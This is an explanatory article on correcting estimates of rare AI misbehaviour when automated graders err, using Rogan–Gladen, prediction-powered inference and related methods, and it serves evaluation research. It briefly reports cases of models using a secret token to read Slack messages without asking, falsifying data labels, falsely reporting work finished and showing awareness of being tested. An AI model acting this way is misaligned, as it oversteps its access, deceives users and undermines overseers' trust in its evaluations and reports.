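# Correcting Estimates of Rare AI Misbehaviour with Human-Labelled Data

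## Flagged rates, true rates and the two kinds of grading error

AI developers and outside evaluators test models for misbehaviour, such as falsely reporting that work is finished, trying to get round an access control, or deleting data that nobody asked them to delete. Much of this misbehaviour is rare in current models. To estimate how rare, evaluators run a model many times, use an automated grader to flag the runs that went wrong, and report the percentage flagged. Graders make mistakes, and when real cases are few, the mistakes can outnumber them. Epidemiologists have known since at least the 1970s how to correct such a percentage using a smaller sample whose true status is known, and AI evaluators have begun to borrow their methods.

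### From many runs to one percentage

Every run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to analyse a large number of transcripts. Researchers read some of them, turn a broad worry into specific signs to look for, build a grader to detect those signs, and check the grader against human labels before they use its results. The grader may be a simple script, but a script can miss behaviour that is worded in unexpected ways. When Dubois and colleagues searched cybersecurity transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they found a few refusals and missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. For behaviour without a fixed wording, the grader is therefore usually a language model with written instructions.

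OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new one, while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor gave every result a severity from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or above.

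Collections of AI transcripts can be too large for anyone to read in full. The UK AI Security Institute gathered 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 tasks for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and many were longer than 10,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes for a 10,000-word transcript, and more than two working years for 6,390 of them. Other collections are larger. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in its work on predicting a model's behaviour before release, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluation runs of 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task.

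Rare misbehaviour is hard to measure by reading a small random sample of transcripts. If 0.2% of transcripts contain the misbehaviour, a person who reads 500 should expect to find one case and has a 37% chance of finding none. Collecting 100 real cases this way, roughly the number that Mohl and colleagues wanted for a usable measurement of a grader's sensitivity, would mean reading about 50,000 transcripts. The grader therefore labels most of the transcripts, and its errors affect the estimated rate.

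### A running example

Suppose an evaluator collects 20,000 transcripts, of which 40 really contain the misbehaviour. The grader catches 90% of the real cases and correctly passes over 99.5% of the innocent transcripts, meaning those without the misbehaviour. To the nearest whole transcript, the expected result is this:

| | Misbehaviour present | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 100 | 136 |
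| Not flagged | 4 | 19,860 | 19,864 |
| Total | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |

The raw rate, p, is the share of transcripts that the grader flags, here 136 out of 20,000, or 0.68%. The true rate, θ, is the share of transcripts from the tested situations that contain the misbehaviour as the evaluator has defined it, here 0.2%. An evaluator who publishes the raw rate therefore reports more than three times the true rate. The true rate in tests may also differ from the model's propensity, which is how likely the model is to misbehave in the situations it will meet in use.

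A grader can miss a real case or flag an innocent transcript, and each kind of error has its own measure. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of real cases that the grader flags (36 of 40, or 90%). Machine-learning papers often call it "recall". Specificity, q0, is the share of innocent transcripts that the grader does not flag, 99.5% here. The false-positive rate is 1 − q0, or 0.5%.

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the misbehaviour. In the example it is 36 out of 136, or about 26%. About three flags in four are therefore wrong, not one in 200 as the false-positive rate of 0.5% might suggest, because that rate is a share of the nearly 20,000 transcripts without the misbehaviour.

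Youden's J combines the two kinds of error into one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This equals the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so J is the difference between the grader's chance of flagging a transcript that contains the misbehaviour and its chance of flagging one that doesn't. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and the grader in the example has 0.895. Plain accuracy is close to useless as a measure of quality when the behaviour is rare, because a grader that never flags anything would be right about 99.8% of the transcripts in the example, even though its J is 0.

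The grader's accuracy in the example is optimistic. Mohl and colleagues measured language-model graders against human labels on a related job, finding flaws in benchmarks. One of the better results came from a GPT-5.4 grader for tasks that a model could pass by guessing, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86% (J = 0.79). At the low end, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 grader for broken tools had a sensitivity of 17% and a specificity of 92% (J = 0.09), barely better than flagging at random. Across four kinds of flaw and four ways of using the two models, alone or combined, no specificity was above 98%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximise their graders' performance and benchmark flaws are not misbehaviour. Still, a specificity of 98% in the running example would mean about 400 false flags and at most 40 real ones.

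### How the true rate turns into the raw rate

Every flag falls either on a real case or on an innocent transcript. Real cases make up a share θ of all transcripts, and the grader flags a share q1 of them, which contributes θ·q1 to the raw rate. Innocent transcripts make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly flags a share 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two contributions gives the expected raw rate:

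p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

With the example's numbers, the raw rate is 0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.005 = 0.0018 + 0.00499, or about 0.68%. Most of it comes from the second term, the false positives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for a model's accuracy, where a "positive" is a correct answer rather than a case of misbehaviour.

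Collecting the terms in θ gives a more revealing form:

p = (1 − q0) + J·θ

The expected raw rate is a straight line in the true rate, starting at the false-positive rate with slope J. If the grader is better than chance, it cannot fall below the false-positive rate. In the running example, a model that never misbehaved would still have an expected raw rate of 0.5%.

The line also determines whether the raw rate is too high or too low. Lee and colleagues show that it is too high when the true rate is below (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1) and too low when the true rate is above that point. The crossover is at 75% for a grader with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%, and at about 4.8% for the much better grader in the running example. Below the crossover, false positives outnumber missed cases, and the true rate of rare misbehaviour is well within this range.

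Comparisons between models suffer too. Suppose a developer halves the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. The raw rate falls from 0.68% to 0.59%, and what was a halving looks like an improvement of 13%. The same could apply to OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol. If, purely for illustration, 20 of the flags in each run were false, the real cases would number 14 and 53, and the reduction would be 74% where the flags alone give 53%. False flags that fall equally on both models make them look more alike than they are. (If the grader errs more often on one model than on the other, the comparison can go wrong in either direction.)

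Once q1 and q0 are known, θ is the only unknown in the identity, so an evaluator can solve for it. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the boundaries of their assignment, does this for its judge, which over-flags.

### Why precision collapses when misbehaviour is rare

Precision is the fraction of the raw rate that comes from real cases, θ·q1/p, so it depends on the true rate as well as on the grader. In the table below, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity grades 20,000 transcripts, and only the model's behaviour changes.

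| True rate | Real cases flagged | Innocents flagged | Raw rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,600 | 80 | 18.4% | 98% |
| 5% | 900 | 95 | 4.98% | 90% |
| 1% | 180 | 99 | 1.40% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 36 | 100 | 0.68% | 26% |
| 0.05% | 9 | 100 | 0.54% | 8% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0.50% | 0% |

The number of false flags rises only from 80 to 100, because nearly all transcripts in every row but the first don't contain the behaviour. The real cases, however, become scarce. A specificity of 99.5% is excellent for behaviour that occurs in a fifth of transcripts, and an evaluator could take the flags more or less at face value. At a rate of 0.2%, the same specificity means that most flags are wrong. The same problem arises when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, a comparison that OpenAI made in 2025 about flagging rare conversations.

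The useful measure of the grader here is its likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. This is how many times more likely a flag is on a real case than on an innocent transcript. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, gives the general result. When 1% of cases are real, a flag is right at least half the time only if the ratio is 99 or more. The required ratio rises steeply as the true rate falls, reaching 499 at 0.2%. The grader in the running example has a ratio of 180.

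Almost all the possible improvement in precision would come from higher specificity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 26% to 29%. With sensitivity still at 90%, a precision of 50% requires a specificity of about 99.82%, and a precision of 90% requires about 99.98%, or four false flags in the whole collection. Graders can reach specificities in that range when they look only for serious and fairly distinctive behaviour. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 results at severity 3 or above, so even if every flag was wrong, its specificity at that threshold was about 99.94% on those tasks, assuming that misbehaviour was rare there.

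That does not settle how many of the 34 were real. A specificity of 99.95% would on its own produce about 27 false flags among that many innocent results. Some of the flags look correct. OpenAI describes a case in which Astra, asked to investigate duplicate notifications, extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Severity 4 means behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that its monitor has only ever fired at that level by mistake or on synthetic cases made to check it, so its precision there on real traffic has so far been zero.

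Precision depends on the true rate, so a precision figure from one collection of transcripts does not apply to another with a different true rate. Suppose the evaluator tests the running example's grader on a set that is half real cases and half innocent transcripts. Its precision is 99.4% on that set, but the same grader's precision is only 26% on the 20,000 transcripts of the actual test. Because real cases were scarce, Mohl and colleagues had people label more flagged transcripts than a random draw would contain, then reweighted the results to match the full collection. Without the reweighting, their figures would have described only the labelled set.

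### Three gaps behind one percentage

Grading error is the gap between the raw rate and the true rate, and more runs do not shrink it. A standard 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. In the running example, the interval for the raw rate would run from about 0.57% to 0.79%. With ten times as many transcripts, it would narrow to between 0.64% and 0.72%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 0.2% because they are calculated as if every flag were correct, so the extra transcripts would only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

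Such an interval does measure sampling error. Even with a perfect grader, a second batch of 20,000 transcripts from the same model and tasks could easily contain anywhere from about 28 to 52 real cases instead of exactly 40, giving an observed rate between 0.14% and 0.26%. More runs reduce this error. When people label a sample to measure the grader's errors, that sample adds its own sampling error, which is often the larger of the two because the sample is much smaller than the full collection.

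Even if every verdict is correct and the number of runs is very large, the rate measured in a test can be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. Evaluators often pick tasks because earlier models failed them, which raises the measured rate. A model's recognition that it is being tested may lower it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that conventional evaluations differ from real use in how often models show awareness of being tested, while replayed conversations come close to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) used replayed user conversations to estimate that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, which means fewer than five violations in 10,000. OpenAI warned that replays are limited because user traffic changes over time and the full range of contexts a model meets is hard to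 reconstruct. It also expected the violation rate in actual use to be lower, because the test left out the other safeguards around the model.

Small changes to the test situation can matter as much as any of this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. It also voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed it. Because of that awareness, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

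## Correcting a rate with the grader's measured error rates

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can calculate the true rate from the raw rate with one line of algebra. Measuring the error rates precisely enough is harder, and when misbehaviour is rare, nearly all the difficulty comes from the false-positive rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The expected raw rate is p = (1 − q0) + J·θ. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives the true rate:

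θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With the running example's numbers, the corrected rate is (0.0068 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.995 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.0018 / 0.895, or 0.2%, which is the true rate.

The same calculation can be done with counts of transcripts. If all 20,000 were innocent, the grader would flag about 100 of them. It flagged 136, an excess of 36. Replacing an innocent transcript with a real case raises the expected number of flags by 0.895, because the grader flags a real case with probability 0.9 and an innocent transcript with probability 0.005. Dividing 36 by 0.895 gives about 40 real cases.

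The physician Walter Rogan and the biostatistician Beth Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues recount in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that the pair also argued a procedure should only be called a "test" if it detects disease better than chance. Here, this means J must be above zero. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero, and no number of transcripts will be enough to estimate the true rate.

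A small J is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply. In Mohl and colleagues' tests, the grader for broken tools had a J of 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in its raw rate would become an error of 11 points in the corrected rate.

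The correction also gives no useful estimate when the grader flags nothing. In one batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the automated grader raised no flags while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the formula returned zero or less.

### Error rates measured on a small sample

Evaluators rarely know q0 and q1, so they estimate both from a calibration set of transcripts that both people and the grader have labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method for an automated judge that decides whether two reviewers' comments are similar. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%), and the study applied those figures to 65,704 pairs. Wherever the judge called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the study set the corrected rate to zero. That threshold is the judge's error rate on dissimilar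 pairs, which comes from only three mistakes among 94. It would have been 2.1% with two mistakes and 4.3% with four.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example that shows the same weakness more clearly. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. A separate study compared the rapid test with a laboratory test and found a sensitivity of 94.1% among 221 infected women and a specificity of 96.9% among 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's random error) of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error comes from estimating the specificity from only 32 women, one of whom tested positive. If none had, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been about −1%.

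A calibration sample of 400 innocent transcripts would be much better than one of 32, but the running example also needs a more precise calibration. A grader with a specificity of 99.5% makes two mistakes on average in 400 innocent transcripts, though the actual number varies by chance. The table shows the corrected rate for different numbers of mistakes, given a raw rate of 0.68% and a sensitivity of 90%.

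| False flags among 400 innocent transcripts | Chance | Measured specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% | 0.76% |
| 1 | 27% | 99.75% | 0.48% |
| 2 | 27% | 99.5% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 18% | 99.25% | −0.08% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 99% or less | −0.36% or less |

In about one in three calibration studies, the evaluator would get a negative rate and presumably report it as zero. In two out of five, the corrected rate would be at least twice the true rate. An error in sensitivity matters far less. If the calibration set gave an estimate of 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 0.20% to 0.23%.

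### Three sources of variance

Rogan and Gladen's variance formula makes the comparison exact. For n test transcripts and a calibration set with m0 innocent transcripts and m1 real cases, it reads:

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Each of the three terms in the brackets is the sampling variance of one measured share, multiplied by the square of a weight that reflects how strongly the corrected rate responds to that share. The first term is for the raw rate, the second for the specificity and the third for the sensitivity. When misbehaviour is rare, the specificity's weight, 1 − θ, is close to one and the sensitivity's weight, θ, is close to zero, because the specificity affects nearly every transcript in the test and the sensitivity affects only the few real cases.

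The next table shows how much each term contributes to the standard error, in percentage points. It uses the running example's grader, with 20,000 test transcripts, 400 labelled innocent transcripts and 100 labelled real cases. The total standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions.

| True rate | From the test sample | From specificity | From sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
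| 20% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The correction works well for misbehaviour that occurs in 20% of transcripts, where the standard error is 4% of that rate. When misbehaviour occurs in 0.2% of transcripts, the standard error is twice the rate, and the specificity term accounts for 97% of the variance.

More test transcripts would not help, since they shrink only the first term. Labelling more innocent transcripts would help, but slowly. With 400 of them labelled, the standard error of the measured specificity is about 0.35 percentage points (0.39 after division by J), which is larger than the 0.2% that the evaluator wants to estimate. Halving a standard error takes four times as many labels, so cutting the specificity's from 0.35 to 0.05 points would take about 19,900. That is almost as many as the 19,960 innocent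 transcripts in the whole test set, and people who had read that many could count the real cases directly.

The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Twenty runs of the same task carry less information than runs of 20 different tasks, because they often succeed or fail together, and a grader that misreads one may misread the rest. The study of AI reviewers had the same problem with comments on the same paper. It repeated the following procedure 10,000 times: draw whole papers at random with replacement, recalculate the raw rate, draw a new sensitivity and specificity from their sampling distributions, and apply the correction. It used the middle 95% of the results as its interval. An evaluator could resample whole tasks in the same way. The calibration set should also be separate from the test transcripts, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026)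 assumes when it derives the estimator's distribution for large samples.

Comparing two models avoids much of the difficulty. If the grader has the same error rates on both, the false-positive rate cancels when the evaluator subtracts one raw rate from the other, and the difference in true rates is the difference in raw rates divided by J. For the developer who halves the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, with 20,000 transcripts before and after, each corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, but the difference has a standard error of only about 0.09 points. That is still too large to establish an improvement, though here more runs would help. This method depends on the error rates being equal. Edwards and colleagues caution that where error rates differ between groups of patients, each group needs its own.

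### An interval that allows for all three

The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors works badly when a calibration set contains only a few grader mistakes. If it contains none, the estimated specificity is 100% and its estimated variance is zero, so the interval includes no uncertainty about the specificity. Lang and Reiczigel proposed a remedy in 2014, and Lee and colleagues adopt it for language-model judges.

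The method first adds about two flagged and two unflagged imaginary transcripts to the test sample, and one correct and one incorrect imaginary verdict to each half of the calibration set. It then recalculates the corrected rate and its variance from the adjusted counts. The interval's centre is the corrected rate, shifted slightly to allow for the estimate's dependence on q0 and q1, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The method cuts off any part below 0% or above 100%.

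In the running example, suppose the calibration results match the grader's true error rates exactly, with 398 of 400 innocent transcripts and 90 of 100 real cases graded correctly. The adjusted specificity is 399/402, or 99.25%, and the adjusted sensitivity is 91/102, or 89.2%. The one imaginary mistake added to the innocent transcripts raises the estimated false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.75%, an increase larger than the true rate of misbehaviour. The interval runs from −1.04% to 0.88%, which becomes 0% to 0.88% after truncation. If all 136 flags had been right, the true rate would have been about 0.76%, so the interval is consistent both with a model that never misbehaves and with a grader that never raises a false alarm.

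Simulations support the Lang–Reiczigel method and its wide intervals. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, generated about a million data sets from 1,000 combinations of true rate, sensitivity, specificity and sample size. The Lang–Reiczigel intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time and were slightly conservative. Four older methods gave much shorter intervals, which contained the true rate much less often and which Flor and colleagues regard as unwarranted certainty. Three of these methods treat sensitivity and specificity as exactly known, and the fourth, from Rogan and Gladen, relies on a normal approximation that performs poorly.

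Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, 100 of each true label. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. At all but a few of those rates, ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate. The adjusted intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every rate. The pattern was the same for three other combinations of sensitivity and specificity, and for calibration sets of 500.

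Neither simulation tested rare events in detail. Flor and colleagues drew their true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so only about ten of their 1,000 combinations would have had a rate below 1%. Lee and colleagues used steps of five percentage points, so they tested no rates between 0% and 5%. An interval can also have good coverage but be too wide to use. For Lee and colleagues' simulated judge, the variance formula gives a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points at a true rate of 5%.

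Their test on real data has the same limitation. It used Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs, then measured its errors on a random 10% of the human votes and used them to correct its verdicts on the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error in the win rates of six models close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide give some information about a win rate but would give almost none about misbehaviour that occurs in one run out of 500.

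### Choosing which transcripts to label

Since the specificity term dominates, most of the labels should go to innocent transcripts. Lee and colleagues give a rule for the split that makes the interval as short as possible:

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √κ · m1, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1)

In the running example, κ is 0.005/0.1, or 0.05, and its square root is about 0.22. With a raw rate p of 0.68%, 1/p − 1 is about 146. Multiplying the two gives about 33, so the evaluator should label 33 innocent transcripts for each real case. With 1,000 labels, that is 971 innocent transcripts and 29 real cases. The standard error is then 0.26 percentage points, a worthwhile improvement on the 0.36 from an even split, but still larger than the rate being estimated.

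The rule assumes that the grader is accurate enough for the raw rate to approximate the true rate, which fails when most flags are false. Minimising the variance directly, using the true rate of 0.2%, gives a ratio of about 117 to one. Raising the ratio from 33 to 117 would reduce the standard error by less than 1%, so the mistake matters little here.

Two practical problems matter more. The first is the size of the pilot sample. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating κ from, for example, ten transcripts of each kind. A grader with 99.5% specificity would get all ten transcripts without misbehaviour right 95% of the time, so the pilot could hardly distinguish it from a perfect grader or from one with 98% specificity. The second problem is finding real cases, which can't be identified until someone labels them. A random sample of a thousand transcripts would contain only about two. Taking extra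 real cases from the flagged transcripts would inflate the estimate of sensitivity, because the grader has by definition caught all of them. Real cases can instead come from another model or from a deliberately provoked set, because the Rogan–Gladen estimator requires the calibration set to have the same error rates as the test set, but not the same share of real cases.

### Whether the correction is worth the labels

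People who can label a calibration set could instead label a random sample of test transcripts and report the share that contain the misbehaviour, without using a grader. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than this for the same number of labels, m, assuming unlimited graded transcripts and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q.

Counting by hand has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. For the correction, a random calibration set contains about (1 − θ)m innocent transcripts and θm real cases. Putting these into the variance formula makes θ drop out, leaving q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² divided by m. The correction is therefore at least as precise when

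θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

The left side is largest at a true rate of 50%, where an accuracy of about 85% is enough. The grader needs 93% accuracy at a true rate of 10%, 99.0% at 1%, and 99.9% at 0.1%. For rare misbehaviour, the grader's error rate must therefore be no higher than the rate of misbehaviour.

Most graders make the two kinds of error at different rates, and the same comparison can be done without assuming that they are equal. When misbehaviour is rare, the correction needs fewer labels than a plain human count for the same margin of error if the grader's precision times its sensitivity is above one half. In the running example the product is 0.26 × 0.9, or about 0.24, so the correction would need more than three times as many labels as the plain count. With the sensitivity unchanged, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.86% for the two methods to need the same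 number of labels.

At these rates, even a plain human count would need about 8,000 labels to reach a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, while the correction would need more than 25,000.

Averaged over many repetitions, the corrected rate is closer to the truth than the raw rate, but any single corrected rate may be further away. Mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, measures the total error. The correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can raise the mean squared error, and researchers estimating prevalence need a way to decide whether to use it. *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* (Greiner, 2003) addressed that decision for veterinary epidemiology.

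*Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) presents calculations of bias and noise for official statistics, such as the share of Dutch houses with solar panels. With a poor classifier (60% and 70% accurate on the two classes), a true rate of 50% and 1,000 labels, the typical error was 5.000 percentage points for the raw rate and 5.003 for the corrected rate. The correction removed nearly all the bias but added about as much noise. Estimating the rate from the labelled sample alone gave a typical error of 1.6 points.

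In the running example, the raw rate's typical error is 0.48 points, almost all of it bias. The correction reduces the error to 0.40 points with 400 innocent labels but increases it to 0.56 points with 200, and the break-even point is around 270. Reporting negative estimates as zero reduces the error with 200 labels to about 0.36 points. However, mean squared error is a poor guide when the true rate is this close to zero, because an evaluator who reported 0% without grading anything would be off by only 0.2 points.

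Kloos and colleagues also examined a case closer to rare misbehaviour, in which one class made up 2% of the population and the classifier correctly identified 94% of its members and 97% of everything else. With 1,000 labels, the correction cut the typical error from 2.8 percentage points for the raw rate to 0.60. Estimating the rate from the labelled sample alone gave a lower error, 0.44 points. The lowest error, 0.36 points, came from a method that used the same labels and the classifier's outputs to measure what share of the flagged items, and what share of the unflagged ones, belonged to the rare class, without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

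## Correcting a rate by labelling a sample of the results

An evaluator can correct a raw rate without estimating the grader's sensitivity or specificity by having people label some of the transcripts the grader has already judged. The evaluator then uses the differences between their labels and the grader's verdicts to estimate the error in the raw rate. When misbehaviour is rare and the transcripts are chosen at random from the whole collection, the grader's verdicts add little precision. Labelling every flagged transcript and a sample of the rest instead can cut the standard error by more than half.

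### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method, PPI for short, for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. To estimate a rate of misbehaviour, people label m transcripts drawn at random. Let h be the share of those that they judge to be real cases, and f the share of the same transcripts that the grader flags. The estimate is

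θ = p − (f − h)

The term in brackets is the grader's average overstatement in the labelled sample, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the "difference estimator". The 2023 paper extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and proved that the resulting intervals are valid however bad the predictions are. The method doesn't require a model of how the grader errs, but the labelled transcripts must come from the same source as the rest, which a random draw guarantees.

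Suppose people label 500 of the 20,000 transcripts in the running example. The grader flagged three of the 500, and people find one real case, which is among the three. In this sample, the grader overstated the rate by two in 500, or 0.4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.68% − 0.40% = 0.28%.

That is close to the true rate of 0.2%, but another sample could easily give a very different estimate. A random sample of 500 transcripts contains 2.5 false flags on average, and each one lowers the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, as much as the true rate itself. If the sample contains no missed cases, the estimate is 0.68% with no false flags and −0.12% with four. Nearly one sample in four would give a negative estimate.

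The standard error confirms the problem. The variance of the PPI estimate is

Var(θ) = (variance of verdict minus label)/m + p(1 − p)/n

where n is the number of graded transcripts. In the running example the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, and the second raises it to 0.33. Ignoring the grader and reporting h, the share of real cases among the 500 labels, has a standard error of only 0.20 points. An evaluator who uses PPI here has paid for 20,000 automated verdicts and ended up with a worse estimate.

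The reason is that the error of a human count depends on how many real cases there are, while the error of PPI depends on how often the grader and the human disagree. The collection holds 40 real cases but 104 disagreements (100 false flags and four misses). Missed cases count towards both totals, so the difference between the totals depends only on the numbers of true and false flags. With plenty of graded transcripts, plain PPI therefore beats a human count only if true flags outnumber false ones, which means the grader's precision must be above one half. At a specificity of 99.98%, precision would reach 90% and the standard error of PPI with 500 labels would fall to about 0.09 points.

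### Choosing how far to trust the grader

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledge that the original method can do worse than human labels alone when predictions are inaccurate. Their remedy is a weight, λ, on the grader's contribution:

θ = h + λ(p − f)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human count. The term in brackets compares the share of flags in the whole collection with the share in the labelled sample. If the sample contains too many flags, it probably also contains too many real cases, so the formula lowers the estimate a little. Because p and f are equal on average, the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even with a biased grader, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes.

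The best λ has a simple meaning when verdicts are yes or no. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives it as

λ = n/(n + m) × (share of real cases among flagged transcripts − share among unflagged ones)

In the running example, the share of real cases is 26% among flagged transcripts, which is the grader's precision, and close to zero among unflagged ones. The factor in front is 0.98, so the best λ is about 0.26. Plain PPI counts each extra flag as one extra case, but in this collection an extra flag corresponds to about a quarter of a case on average.

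If a labelled sample of 500 results contains five flags, only one of them real, and no missed cases, the human count gives a rate of 0.20%. Plain PPI gives −0.12%, because flags are more common in the sample than in the full set of results. PPI with λ = 0.26 gives 0.12%. Over many samples, this weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.175 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for the human count, and its variance is 23% lower. The human count would need about 150 more labels to match that variance.

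Grading more transcripts would not improve on this by much. The largest possible proportional reduction in variance is the squared correlation between the human label and the grader's verdict. For rare misbehaviour, that is almost exactly precision times sensitivity, which is 0.24 here. The Rogan–Gladen correction beats a human count only when the same product exceeds one half, whereas a well-tuned λ gives some benefit with any grader that is better than chance.

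The evaluator has to estimate λ, which is hard with few labels. In 37% of samples of 500, people find no real case. The estimated relationship between label and verdict is then zero, so λ is also zero, and the method returns a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that tuning is essentially never worse than either alternative, but their guarantee is for large samples, and 500 labels with an average of one real case are too few for it to apply. An evaluator with a rough idea of the grader's precision from earlier work could avoid part of the problem by fixing λ in advance, but would still need an interval that does not depend on the observed variance.

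### How the methods compare

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* puts these estimators and Rogan–Gladen into one framework. It asks what the smallest possible variance is for a given set of labels and verdicts, and answers with the efficient influence function, a tool from statistical theory that identifies the best estimator for large samples. For yes-or-no labels, the answer is familiar:

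θ = p × (share of real cases among labelled flags) + (1 − p) × (share among labelled non-flags)

This method had the lowest error in Kloos and colleagues' calculation for a class making up 2% of the population. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ matches it, as does maximum likelihood, which estimates the true rate, sensitivity and specificity as the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Plain PPI has a larger variance than these three, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest, except with a perfect grader.

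For the running example, with 500 random labels and 20,000 graded transcripts, the variance formulas give these values:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Labels a plain human count would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.36 | 150 |
| Plain PPI | 0.33 | 190 |
| Human labels only | 0.20 | 500 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.175 | 650 |

The Rogan–Gladen figure is generous, since a sample with one real case or none can hardly measure sensitivity.

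The simulations in the same paper used 2,000 items, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, 70% or 80%. Human labels covered 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. Across 1,000 runs of each combination, intervals around the raw rate often missed the true rate, while intervals from the corrected methods generally had close to nominal coverage. When the judge was equally accurate on both classes, intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge was 60% accurate on each class, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

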